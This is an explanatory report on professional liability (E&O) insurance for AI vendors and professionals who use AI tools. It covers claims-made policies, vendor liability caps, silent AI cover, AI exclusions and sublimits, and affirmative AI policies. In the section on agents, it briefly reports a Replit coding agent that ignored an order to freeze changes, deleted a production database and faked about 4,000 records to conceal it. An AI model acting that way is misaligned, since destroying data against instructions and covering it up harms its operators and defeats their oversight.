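# Errors and omissions insurance for AI vendors and AI-assisted services

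## How errors and omissions insurance works and how AI mistakes become claims

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a client claims that a professional or supplier caused a loss by doing their work badly. Lawyers, accountants, architects and consultants buy it. It is also called professional liability insurance, professional indemnity insurance (in Britain and Australia) and, among lawyers and doctors, malpractice insurance. Suppliers of software and technology services, including AI vendors (companies that sell AI models or products built on them), buy a version called technology E&O insurance.

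The standard business policy, commercial general liability insurance, covers bodily injury (such as when a visitor slips on a wet floor), property damage, and a short list of personal and advertising injuries such as libel. E&O insurance is for purely financial losses, such as when a client loses money because a contract review missed a clause. Most of the mistakes AI systems make in office work cost somebody money without hurting anyone physically, so many of the resulting claims are made under E&O policies.

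Traditional E&O policies address human error, whereas AI brings failures that start in an algorithm. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association (the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's of London), describe this as the report's core issue. Whether the difference matters in a given case depends on the policy's terms.

### One claim, step by step

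A policy covers mistakes only in the professional services it lists. A law firm's policy, for example, covers legal services to clients. If the firm builds a contract-review tool and licenses it to other firms, a complaint about the tool may fall outside the policy because the firm is acting as a software vendor.

The client must also allege a wrongful act, which policies usually define as a negligent act, error or omission in the listed services. Even a weak allegation triggers the insurer's duties. To win, however, the client generally has to show that the professional failed to take reasonable care. A wrong answer from an AI tool does not by itself make anyone negligent, but a lawyer who passes it on without checking it very likely is negligent.

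Nearly all E&O policies are "claims-made", which means a claim is covered by the policy in force when it arrives, provided the mistake happened after a cut-off date in the policy. Suppose a firm's AI tool misses something in 2025 and the client finds out and makes a claim in 2027. The 2027 policy applies, so if the insurer added an AI exclusion at that year's renewal, the firm has lost its cover for the 2025 work, even though its policy at the time had no such exclusion. A firm that already suspects a problem can often protect itself by reporting it before the renewal, but it can't report a mistake nobody has noticed, and AI is prone to making mistakes that go unnoticed.

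The insured pays the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. A policy may also set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece about cyber insurance, gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays $500,000 for an AI claim. In many E&O policies, legal fees for defending a claim come out of the same limit as damages, so longer litigation leaves less money for the client.

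Even when a claim is valid, E&O policies commonly exclude some losses, such as fines and court sanctions. If a judge sanctions a lawyer for citing cases that an AI system invented, the lawyer will probably have to pay the sanction personally. If the client then loses the case and sues for malpractice, that suit is an ordinary E&O claim.

Policies also commonly exclude liabilities that the insured has only because it agreed to them in a contract. A vendor that guarantees 99% accuracy has promised more than reasonable care. If the product achieves only 97%, the customer can sue on the guarantee without proving negligence, and the vendor's policy may not cover the claim.

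Returned fees are the third usual gap in coverage, and a 2025 case involving Deloitte's Australian firm is an example. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned Deloitte to review the system it uses to apply penalties to welfare recipients, and the resulting report cited works that do not exist. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI tools, which its staff had used to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, had likely contributed to the errors. On 8 September 2025 the department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

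An AI mistake cost a professional firm money, and a typical E&O policy might not have paid any of it. The insurer covers harm the client suffers from bad work, but usually not the fee for that work, since otherwise a firm could do a poor job, refund the fee and recover it from its insurer. If the department had relied on a wrong finding, lost money and sued for the loss, the claim would have been much closer to the kind the policy is meant to cover. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations stood.

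### Suing the vendor, suing the professional

AI vendors face claims when their products fail, while professionals face claims over work they did with AI, usually someone else's. The two groups buy different policies, and different people sue them.

For vendors, the case to watch is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Rejected applicants allege that its AI tools scored, ranked and sometimes automatically rejected them in ways that disproportionately harmed older people, disabled people and certain racial groups. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. In 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claims, HR Dive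 reports. Mobley can now notify people in a similar position, who can opt in, and Workday can present its evidence after discovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In the latest ruling, in June 2026, the court refused most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the third amended complaint, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Claims under California's employment discrimination law can go ahead even for applicants who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from California. The judge also rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable unless its customer was. Workday won some points, including the dismissal of a late claim about Asian American applicants. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday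 has argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people.

Technology E&O may well not pay for a case like Mobley, even though a technology product allegedly did the damage. The law firm Fenwick points out in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that coverage usually depends on the legal nature of the claim much more than on the technology involved. A claim about a software defect may fall under technology E&O, but a claim that a hiring tool discriminated more likely belongs under employment practices liability insurance, or under no policy at all. Employment practices insurance mainly covers claims by people who work for, or apply to, the company that bought it, and the Mobley plaintiffs applied to Workday's customers. A vendor in this position could hold both policies and still have to dispute coverage with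 both insurers.

Liability is simpler for professionals because the law has not changed, and a lawyer is still responsible for the work no matter what produced the first draft. But in 2026, claims started to arrive. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that 7 of 13 lawyers' professional liability insurers in EPIC Law Firm Group's annual claims survey saw an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, a principal at the group, said that in earlier surveys underwriters had worried about AI and questioned law firms about it but had not seen claims.

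Thirteen insurers is a small sample, and the 7 is a count of insurers that noticed a rise. It doesn't show how many claims there were or what they cost, and even a few claims would be a rise if there had been almost none before. Still, the timing fits the growth in AI use. Snape also cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they use generative AI for work, up from 31% a year before. Generative AI invents citations, so insurers should expect more claims as legal professionals use it more.

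### Why the vendor pays so little

A professional who is sued over an AI tool's mistake will want the vendor to pay, but the contract usually prevents or limits this. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees paid over some period, often twelve months. Lion Specialty's industry newsletter *Your E&O form can't tell whether AI-assisted advice is a professional error* describes an AI vendor that capped its liability this way and also disclaimed the accuracy of the model's output. One example is weak evidence about AI contracts in general, but these terms are familiar from software licences.

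A liability cap based on the vendor's fee can be far smaller than the loss, which depends on the value of the work. A tool that costs a few thousand dollars a month can be used to review contracts worth hundreds of millions. Because the client never signed the vendor's contract, the cap limits what the professional can recover from the vendor but not what the client can recover from the professional. It also limits what the vendor's insurer pays, since a liability policy covers only what the vendor legally owes.

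In a hypothetical case, a law firm uses an AI tool to review a contract. The tool misses a clause, the lawyers don't notice, and the client loses $900,000 and sues. Defending the claim costs $150,000, bringing the total to $1,050,000. The firm's E&O policy covers up to $1 million above a $50,000 retention, and defence costs count toward that limit.

The firm pays the first $50,000 of the lawyers' bills. The insurer pays the other $100,000, which leaves $900,000 of the limit, exactly enough for the client. In all the insurer pays $1 million and the firm $50,000. The firm has been paying the vendor $5,000 a month, and the vendor's contract caps its liability at twelve months' fees, or $60,000. Even if the vendor hands over the full $60,000 without a fight, the firm and its insurer still bear $990,000 between them, about 94% of the total. (The insurer, having paid, would normally take over the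 firm's right to pursue the vendor, and the policy would settle who keeps the $60,000.)

The firm paid little in that example only because the case ended early. Suppose the same AI mistake leads to a trial, the defence costs $400,000 and the client wins $900,000. The insurer spends $350,000 on lawyers, which leaves $650,000 for the client. The firm must pay the other $250,000 plus its $50,000 retention, a total of $300,000.

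Policies contain aggregation clauses, which treat related mistakes as one claim with one retention and one limit. Francis-Pike and colleagues note that it could be hard to decide whether such a clause applies when an AI tool has repeated an error in several files. The firm and its insurer will each want the reading that leaves them paying less, and which reading that is depends on the size of the losses. Ignoring defence costs, suppose the invented firm's policy, with its $50,000 retention, pays up to $1 million a claim and $2 million a year. If ten clients lose $200,000 each and the losses count as one claim, the insurer and the firm pay $1 million each. If they count as ten claims, the insurer pays $1.5 million and the firm $500,000. But if the ten clients lose only $40,000 each, the firm pays $50,000 under one claim and the whole $400,000 under ten, because each separate claim falls below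 the retention.

A liability cap binds only the parties who agreed to it. The applicants in *Mobley* have no contract with Workday, so no licence term between Workday and an employer limits what they can seek. Vendors therefore face more exposure to third parties than to their own customers, at least per dollar of harm. A deployer, the business that uses the AI system in its own work, would do well to read the vendor's contract before buying insurance. Underwriters have begun to ask about that contract, and Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* describes the potential gap between a vendor's failure and the insured's responsibility as one of the things they now examine.

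### Silent AI cover

The policy in the law firm example did not need to mention AI. The client alleged that lawyers missed a clause, and the insurer paid because missing a clause is a professional error. This is called silent AI cover, meaning cover for AI losses under a policy that neither includes nor excludes them by name. The term comes from "silent cyber", the cover for hacking losses that insurers discovered about a decade ago in ordinary policies they had never priced for it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that policyholders may find gaps in their cover only when they make a claim.

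*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it fell under policies that don't specify whether AI agents are covered. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight, for example by placing orders, moving funds or changing software. It identifies four problems with silent coverage: insurers have not priced the risk, neither insurers nor policyholders know how a court would interpret the wording, managers cannot see where exposure is accumulating, and nobody learns much from claims scattered across a dozen kinds of policy.

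The 90% figure applies only to AI agents and combines cyber, directors' and officers', general liability and technology E&O policies. The report takes it from a fact sheet by Aon, a broker whose employees are among the report's co-authors. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports the complaint that such a company gains from alarm about existing policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* also reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown.

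There is also contrary evidence for E&O in particular. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from silence on AI towards either explicit cover or exclusion. Yet the September 2026 headline of Rosanes (2026), *Most carriers are silent on AI*, still described most insurers as silent. Both can be true if the insurers that moved first are the conspicuous ones. It seems safe to say that most agent risk falls under policies that don't mention AI, since policies that name it are new and agents have spread quickly, but the precise figure is uncertain.

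The policy's silence on AI helped the hypothetical law firm because a person made a recognisable mistake at the end of the chain. AI agents can act without that person. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, where an AI system produces a wrong output that a person may act on, from action risk, where the system carries out the decision itself. Trout and colleagues give the example of a Replit coding agent that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. If a customer sued over something like this, it might be unclear whose negligent act it was.

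Courts have little trouble deciding who is liable for an AI system's mistakes. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law looks to the people or companies they act for. A Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot told a passenger.

Whether E&O insurance covers an AI agent's mistakes is unsettled. E&O policies typically insure the firm, its partners and its employees, and software is none of these. The firm can reply that it chose the agent, configured it and failed to supervise it, and that those are the firm's own acts. That argument is good when somebody was careless, but it fails if the policy covers only negligent acts and a court holds the firm liable for what the agent did without finding that anyone was negligent. Some British and Australian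 policies cover civil liability more broadly, which would narrow the problem. Lion Specialty, writing about insurers that use AI to make coverage decisions, says the courts have not yet addressed whether a wrong AI determination is a covered professional error or an uncovered system output.

According to Francis-Pike and colleagues' account of the Lloyd's Market Association report, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to spot an error in a language model's output, but will not cover a fault in the insured's own systems or software, which would generally belong under IT or cyber policies. A cyber insurer may not cover such a fault either. Cyber policies are worded for losses caused by an intruder, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and there is no intruder when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. The more autonomy a firm gives its agent, the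 more likely it is that neither its errors and omissions policy nor its cyber policy will cover a loss the agent causes.

Even when the policy wording is settled, someone has to establish what happened. The deployer will blame the developer's model, and the developer will say the deployer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster might rerun the prompts on the underlying model alone, check the data used to adapt it, and review the deployer's instructions. These checks depend on logs the firm must have kept before anything went wrong. Trout and colleagues also expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work.

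## Why some insurers exclude AI

An insurer that doesn't want a court to decide whether its policy covers an AI system's mistakes can exclude them with an endorsement, a document that changes the policy's terms. Insurers that have added these exclusions mostly argue that nobody can yet say what covering AI should cost.

### The case for excluding

Insurers set prices from past claims, and few AI claims have been resolved. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 978% rise in cumulative US generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance. But insurers learn little about cost from a lawsuit until it ends, and most of these suits have little to do with professional mistakes. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier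 Management that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities.

CSIS argues that AI losses also vary too much in size to price. Its examples run from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. That range is misleading for E&O insurers. Anthropic's case was about the books it used to train its models, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. When a lawyer misses a clause, the loss depends on the contract, whether or not an AI tool was involved. Insurers have long experience of what missed clauses cost, but they don't know how often AI will make lawyers miss them.

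Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded, in a passage CSIS quotes, that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". Two law firms can look identical on an application form even if one checks everything its AI tools produce and the other checks nothing. If both pay the same premium, the careless firm pays less relative to its risk, so it has more reason to buy (adverse selection). Once insured, the careful firm has less reason to keep paying for the checks (moral hazard).

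Some evidence suggests adverse selection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. Businesses that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover. This hurts only insurers that can't identify those businesses, and insurers could ask customers about their AI use. The Lloyd's survey found that insurers collected little data on AI use when underwriting, so they are partly responsible for their own ignorance. Still, answers on a form are hard to verify and go out of date when the customer changes tools.

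Accumulation, meaning many claims from one cause, is the hardest of these problems to fix by asking questions. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 AI claim. It should expect ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the annual cost stays fairly close to that, and the insurer would see more than 20 claims in a year less than once in 500 years.

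Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits them all. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but it now comes from $500 million in claims in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. An insurer with $20 million in reserve would be safe in the first situation, but the shared fault would bankrupt it, even though the customers and premiums are the same.

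Real firms fall somewhere in between. They use different models, set them up differently and sometimes catch the errors. But CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford to have one AI provider's mistake turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update disabled computers at companies around the world.

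A single error at one customer can also produce many claims. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Joe Lam of Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, adds a commercial argument. Without exclusions, he told Carrier Management, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk." A firm that would otherwise have no policy is better off with an AI exclusion, because it keeps cover for its other mistakes. The argument is weak when a competitor will sell the same policy without the exclusion.

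### The Geneva Association's test

Jia and colleagues assessed generative AI against nine insurability criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. They gave each criterion one of three grades. The worst grade meant a violation of insurability "under traditional insurance models".

| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
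|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Hard to judge where nobody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | Fails: errors could cause massive or systemic losses |
| Average loss | Moderate losses per incident | Fails: fines and reputational damage could be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
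| Information asymmetry | An insurer that knows about as much as its customer | Fails: insurers struggle to verify risks and controls |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty may price out smaller businesses |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make cover less acceptable |
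| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The three failures are the ones that Jia and colleagues single out in their own summary. (CSIS's account of the same test names loss frequency as a failure in one place and average loss in another.)

Jia and colleagues call their grading subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. They graded generative AI as a whole, including deepfakes and copyright, and the result looks different for E&O alone. A policy's limit already caps what the insurer pays for any one firm, so the maximum loss is a problem mainly when losses accumulate across many firms. The average loss from a professional mistake isn't obviously higher when AI contributed to it. Information asymmetry is as bad in E&O as anywhere, and is probably the best reason for an E&O insurer to be cautious. These problems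 don't make AI uninsurable, and Jia and colleagues urge insurers to start with pilot products.

### What the exclusions cover

The best-known AI exclusion comes from the US insurer Berkley, which titled it "absolute". It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged development, deployment or use of AI by "any person or entity". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the exclusion in full.

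Because the exclusion applies to AI use by "any person or entity", a firm that bans AI can still lose cover if a supplier or an expert witness used it. One clause applies to the insured's failure to detect other people's AI-generated content, so an accountant who relies on an AI-forged invoice could be uninsured. Other clauses apply to a chatbot's promises, inadequate AI training and breaches of AI law.

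The definition of AI is just as wide. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That might include a spam filter, and Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that, read literally, the definition could cover machine assistance that companies have used for years.

It is less clear whether Berkley puts this exclusion on E&O policies. National Law Review, Policyholder Pulse and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* all list E&O among the intended products. But the published form, PC 51380 of June 2024, amends directors' and officers', employment practices and fiduciary cover, and none of the three commentaries identifies a separate E&O form. An E&O version may well exist, but a firm would need to check its own policy for the exclusion.

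Verisk's exclusions are narrower but likely to spread further, because so many US insurers build on its forms. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US association of independent insurance agents, describes three optional endorsements dated January 2026:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
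- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, such as libel.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section for products and completed work.

All three are for general liability insurance, which doesn't cover purely financial losses. They matter to professionals because the injured person still sues, and the defendant then looks for another policy to pay. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes an AI-assisted shop drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The general liability insurer may refuse to pay even though project staff reviewed and approved the drawing. An engineer's professional policy would often cover a design error that hurts someone. Many other E&O policies exclude bodily injury and property damage, on the assumption that general liability insurance will pay, so a business with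 one of those could be left without coverage under either policy.

Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. An AI agent built on a language model creates such content whenever it works, so the definition probably includes agents even though it doesn't mention them. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions insurers file increasingly name autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators.

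### Sublimits, and the law firm again

Some insurers set a sublimit for AI losses instead of excluding them. In the cyber and E&O policies that CSIS describes, the sublimit is a small fraction of the full limit. Jia and colleagues likewise found that endorsements extending a policy to AI typically carry sublimits or conditions. An insurer can present such an endorsement as new AI cover even when it reduces the customer's cover. If the old policy never mentioned AI and would have paid a claim in full, a new clause that covers AI errors only up to $100,000 leaves the customer worse off.

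Policy wording makes a large difference to the law firm whose AI tool missed a clause. Because its policy didn't mention AI, the firm paid only its $50,000 retention towards $900,000 in damages and $150,000 in defence costs.

With an absolute exclusion, the insurer pays nothing and the firm pays the full $1,050,000. With a $100,000 AI sublimit that includes defence costs, the firm pays the first $50,000 of its lawyers' bills and the insurer pays the other $100,000. That uses up the sublimit, so the firm must also pay the client $900,000, for a total of $950,000. The vendor's $60,000, if paid, would reduce either total only slightly.

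A small firm may not have $950,000. In that case the client bears part of the loss too, although it had no say in the firm's insurance and may not have known that the firm used AI.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

In most US states, insurers have to file new policy wordings with the regulator, and many of the alarming numbers about AI exclusions are counts of these filings. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, those requests concerned general liability policies, so the figure is weak evidence about E&O.

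Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, reported a much lower approval rate of just over 41%, with under 1% disapproved. Big “I”, which relays these figures, doesn't give the status of the rest, but many were probably still pending, since the data ran only from January to late April 2026. Regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided on, so the two sources agree that disapproval is rare. When regulators did disapprove a filing, they objected to overbroad wording, poor definitions of generative AI, clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with state AI laws.

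Approval of an exclusion lets an insurer use it but doesn't require it to. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that the insurer may save for its riskiest customers or never use. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, for example, told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. But according to CSIS, AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

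Another widely quoted figure is 2,369 AI exclusions "in force". It comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 had taken effect (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These are records of forms, not policies or customers, and an insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, so we can't tell from the count how many businesses have lost cover.

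CSIS also treats a table that Jia and colleagues adapted from Aon as evidence that insurers are retreating. The table sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as lacking cover. But the table goes back to a 2023 fact sheet, which predates the current exclusions, and many of the gaps are for losses that the policy was never meant to cover, such as broken machinery under directors' and officers' insurance.

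The filings suggest that insurers have added few AI exclusions to E&O policies so far. Insuraviews counted roughly 15,000 exclusions of all kinds in the first months of 2026, and only 342 were in professional liability. Many of those concerned industrial chemicals. But about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a main policy has run out, so a firm can have a main policy that covers AI and an additional policy that doesn't. The filings also miss much of the surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks, because surplus lines insurers generally don't have to file their wordings. Some of them were already using AI exclusions before Verisk's forms took effect, according to Big “I”.

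George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. His company sells cover that replaces what they remove. Lam, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, but they had spread by November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports AI exclusions in both general liability and E&O policies, and says that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies.

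### Will the exclusions hold up in court?

McMullin said in July 2026 that there had been no bellwether case on how courts will interpret AI exclusions, and expected the first disputes to arise under directors' and officers' policies and E&O policies. Most of the published legal argument is advice to policyholders and tends to favor them.

Much will depend on how courts read "arising out of" in Verisk's broadest exclusion, which can apply however little of the work AI did, as long as the claim is connected to it. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim. Courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse reports that they have refused to deny cover because of a remote connection.

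United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI only for its marketing and faces a malpractice claim. An insurer might deny the claim if the policy excludes anything "in any way connected to" AI. The firm should win that dispute because the AI had nothing to do with the client's loss.

The firm whose AI tool missed the clause has a much weaker case, because the tool did the work that went wrong. The firm could argue that the real cause was its lawyers' failure to read the contract. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. Lawyers can miss clauses without using AI, so the argument might succeed against a simple "arising out of" exclusion. It would probably fail against Berkley's, which also excludes the breach of any duty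 in the use of AI.

The wording of the client's claim also affects coverage. Berkley's exclusion applies to "alleged" use, and CSIS warns that a plaintiff need only assert, however weakly, that AI was involved. But plaintiffs usually want the insurer to pay, so a well-advised client will allege that the lawyers missed a clause and not mention the software.

If a complaint mixes AI errors with ordinary ones, a US insurer with a duty to defend must generally defend the whole case. Suppose the law firm's insurer defended the whole case, but the AI exclusion then barred payment of the damages. The insurer would pay $100,000 towards the defence and the firm would pay $950,000, the same as under the sublimit.

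The broadest objection to AI exclusions is that they remove most of a professional policy's cover once most professional work involves AI. US courts have often refused to enforce exclusions that take away nearly all the cover a policy promises, or that defeat what the buyer could reasonably expect from it. This argument is strongest for a vendor whose only product is an AI system, because a technology E&O policy that excludes AI covers almost nothing the vendor does. A court could reasonably question whether the premium bought any meaningful cover.

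The argument is weaker for a law firm, at least for now. Missed deadlines, conflicts of interest and mishandled client money can all lead to claims without any AI, so the insurer can say that the policy still covers something. Courts don't usually call cover illusory just because an exclusion has reduced it. A firm that signed a policy with an exclusion titled "absolute" will also struggle to argue that it expected AI cover. The argument will become stronger as firms use AI for calendars, conflict checks and accounts, particularly under a definition as wide as Berkley's. A court might then keep the exclusion but limit it to losses that AI actually caused, which would help the firm with the AI-written marketing but not the one whose AI missed a clause.

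Policyholder Pulse also suggests claiming under policies that predate the exclusions. This can work for general liability, where the policy in force when the injury happened usually pays. It rarely helps with E&O, because nearly all of those policies are claims-made.

A firm therefore does better to negotiate before it renews. Jones Day recommends asking for exceptions for incidental AI use and for traditional risks such as negligence. An exception for incidental use would restore coverage in the marketing case and cost the insurer little. Almost every E&O claim alleges negligence, so an exception for it would restore nearly all the coverage, and an insurer that wanted the exclusion is unlikely to agree. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to keep blanket exclusions and others to make exceptions for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit.

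## Why other insurers cover AI failures explicitly

Some insurers face the same shortage of claims data but explicitly name AI failures as insured events, which is called affirmative AI cover. Most public information about these policies, including what they cover and how well the insurer can judge the risk, comes from the companies that sell them.

### The sellers' case

Sellers say buyers want certainty. In June, CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced explicit AI wording for seven of its policies so that customers wouldn't have to rely on silent cover. Armilla, which writes AI insurance on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, tells AI vendors on its sales page *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* that large customers now require AI insurance in writing. A policy that never mentions AI is hard to use as proof of that cover. Armilla also cites the Geneva Association's survey,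 in which 90% of the buyers indicated a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Indicating a need doesn't show how many would pay for it.

Sellers also argue that ordinary policies have large gaps. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a Gallagher Re report, produced with MIT and the AI insurance seller Testudo, that places hallucinations, algorithmic bias and model drift (performance that worsens over time) outside standard policies. This overstates the gap for professionals, since the hypothetical law firm's silent policy paid its claim. The gap is more serious for autonomous agents and for vendors that guarantee results.

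A better argument is that insurers can test AI systems before insuring them. An insurer can run a contract-review tool on 10,000 old contracts before selling a policy, but it couldn't ask a lawyer to review that many before selling malpractice insurance. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can project a model's probability of failing by examining the model itself, so it doesn't need years of past claims (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*).

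Finally, an insurer that names a risk can charge for it and track what it costs. Zhu argues that insurers should record AI claims under their own categories from the start, rather than mixing them into general cyber and E&O figures.

### Adding AI to an existing policy

Insurers can add AI cover by endorsement, just as they can exclude it. AXA XL launched an early example, which attaches to its cyber policy (AXA XL, 2024). It covers contaminated training data, negligent failure to get permission for training material, and liability under the EU's AI Act. The endorsement is meant for businesses that develop their own generative models and, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*, does not cover risks from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. It would not cover a law firm that bought its AI tool and was sued by a client over a missed clause.

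CFC's June 2026 wordings are much closer to what the law firm needs. The seven policies include technology E&O and professional liability, and CFC lists hallucination, AI-generated content and model drift among the exposures it will address. A professional policy is presumably still triggered by a client's claim that the firm did its work badly, but the insurer can no longer argue that the claim falls outside the policy because an AI tool was involved. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that CFC launched the AI cover in its intellectual property policy in September. That policy was already on the June list, so CFC may be changing its policies one at a time, and a firm should check whether its own includes the new wording.

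FF News' *Leading Insurtech, Counterpart, Addresses Critical Coverage Gap With Affirmative AI Coverage* describes a similar extension to professional liability policies from Counterpart, an insurance technology company. Other endorsements are largely unrelated to clients' claims. Recamara (2026), in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, reports that two new endorsements from the insurer Beazley cover voluntary shutdowns of AI systems and regulatory penalties.

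### Buying a separate AI policy

Insurers disagree about whether AI is a new kind of risk. Nick Line, CFC's chief underwriting officer, says that AI "interacts with the same risks that insurers have always covered", which is why CFC adds AI cover to existing policies. Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, and Armilla treat AI liability as a distinct class of risk that needs its own policy. CFC's view fits the law firm, whose client would bring the same claim if a lawyer had missed the clause without AI, while Chaucer and Armilla's view fits an autonomous agent better.

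Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). The policy is triggered when an AI system fails to perform as intended, including through errors and hallucinations that lead to damages. It pays legal costs and liabilities, so someone must still make a claim against the insured, but the trigger doesn't depend on whether a person was careless. Chaucer offered the policy only to US businesses, though it covered claims worldwide (Chaucer, 2025). Armilla later raised the maximum limit to $25 million and extended the policy to mistakes by AI agents, leaks of private data without a break-in, property damage and regulatory investigations (Armilla, 2026).

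The current terms in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* also cap cover at $5 million per model, so a company with one insured model can't get the full $25 million. In one of Armilla's illustrative scenarios, an AI purchasing agent's accuracy falls below a "Model Metric" set in the policy, and clients claim the cost of its wrong orders. A buyer should ask whether every claim depends on such a metric, because a contract-review tool can stay above 95% accuracy and still miss a clause that costs a client $900,000.

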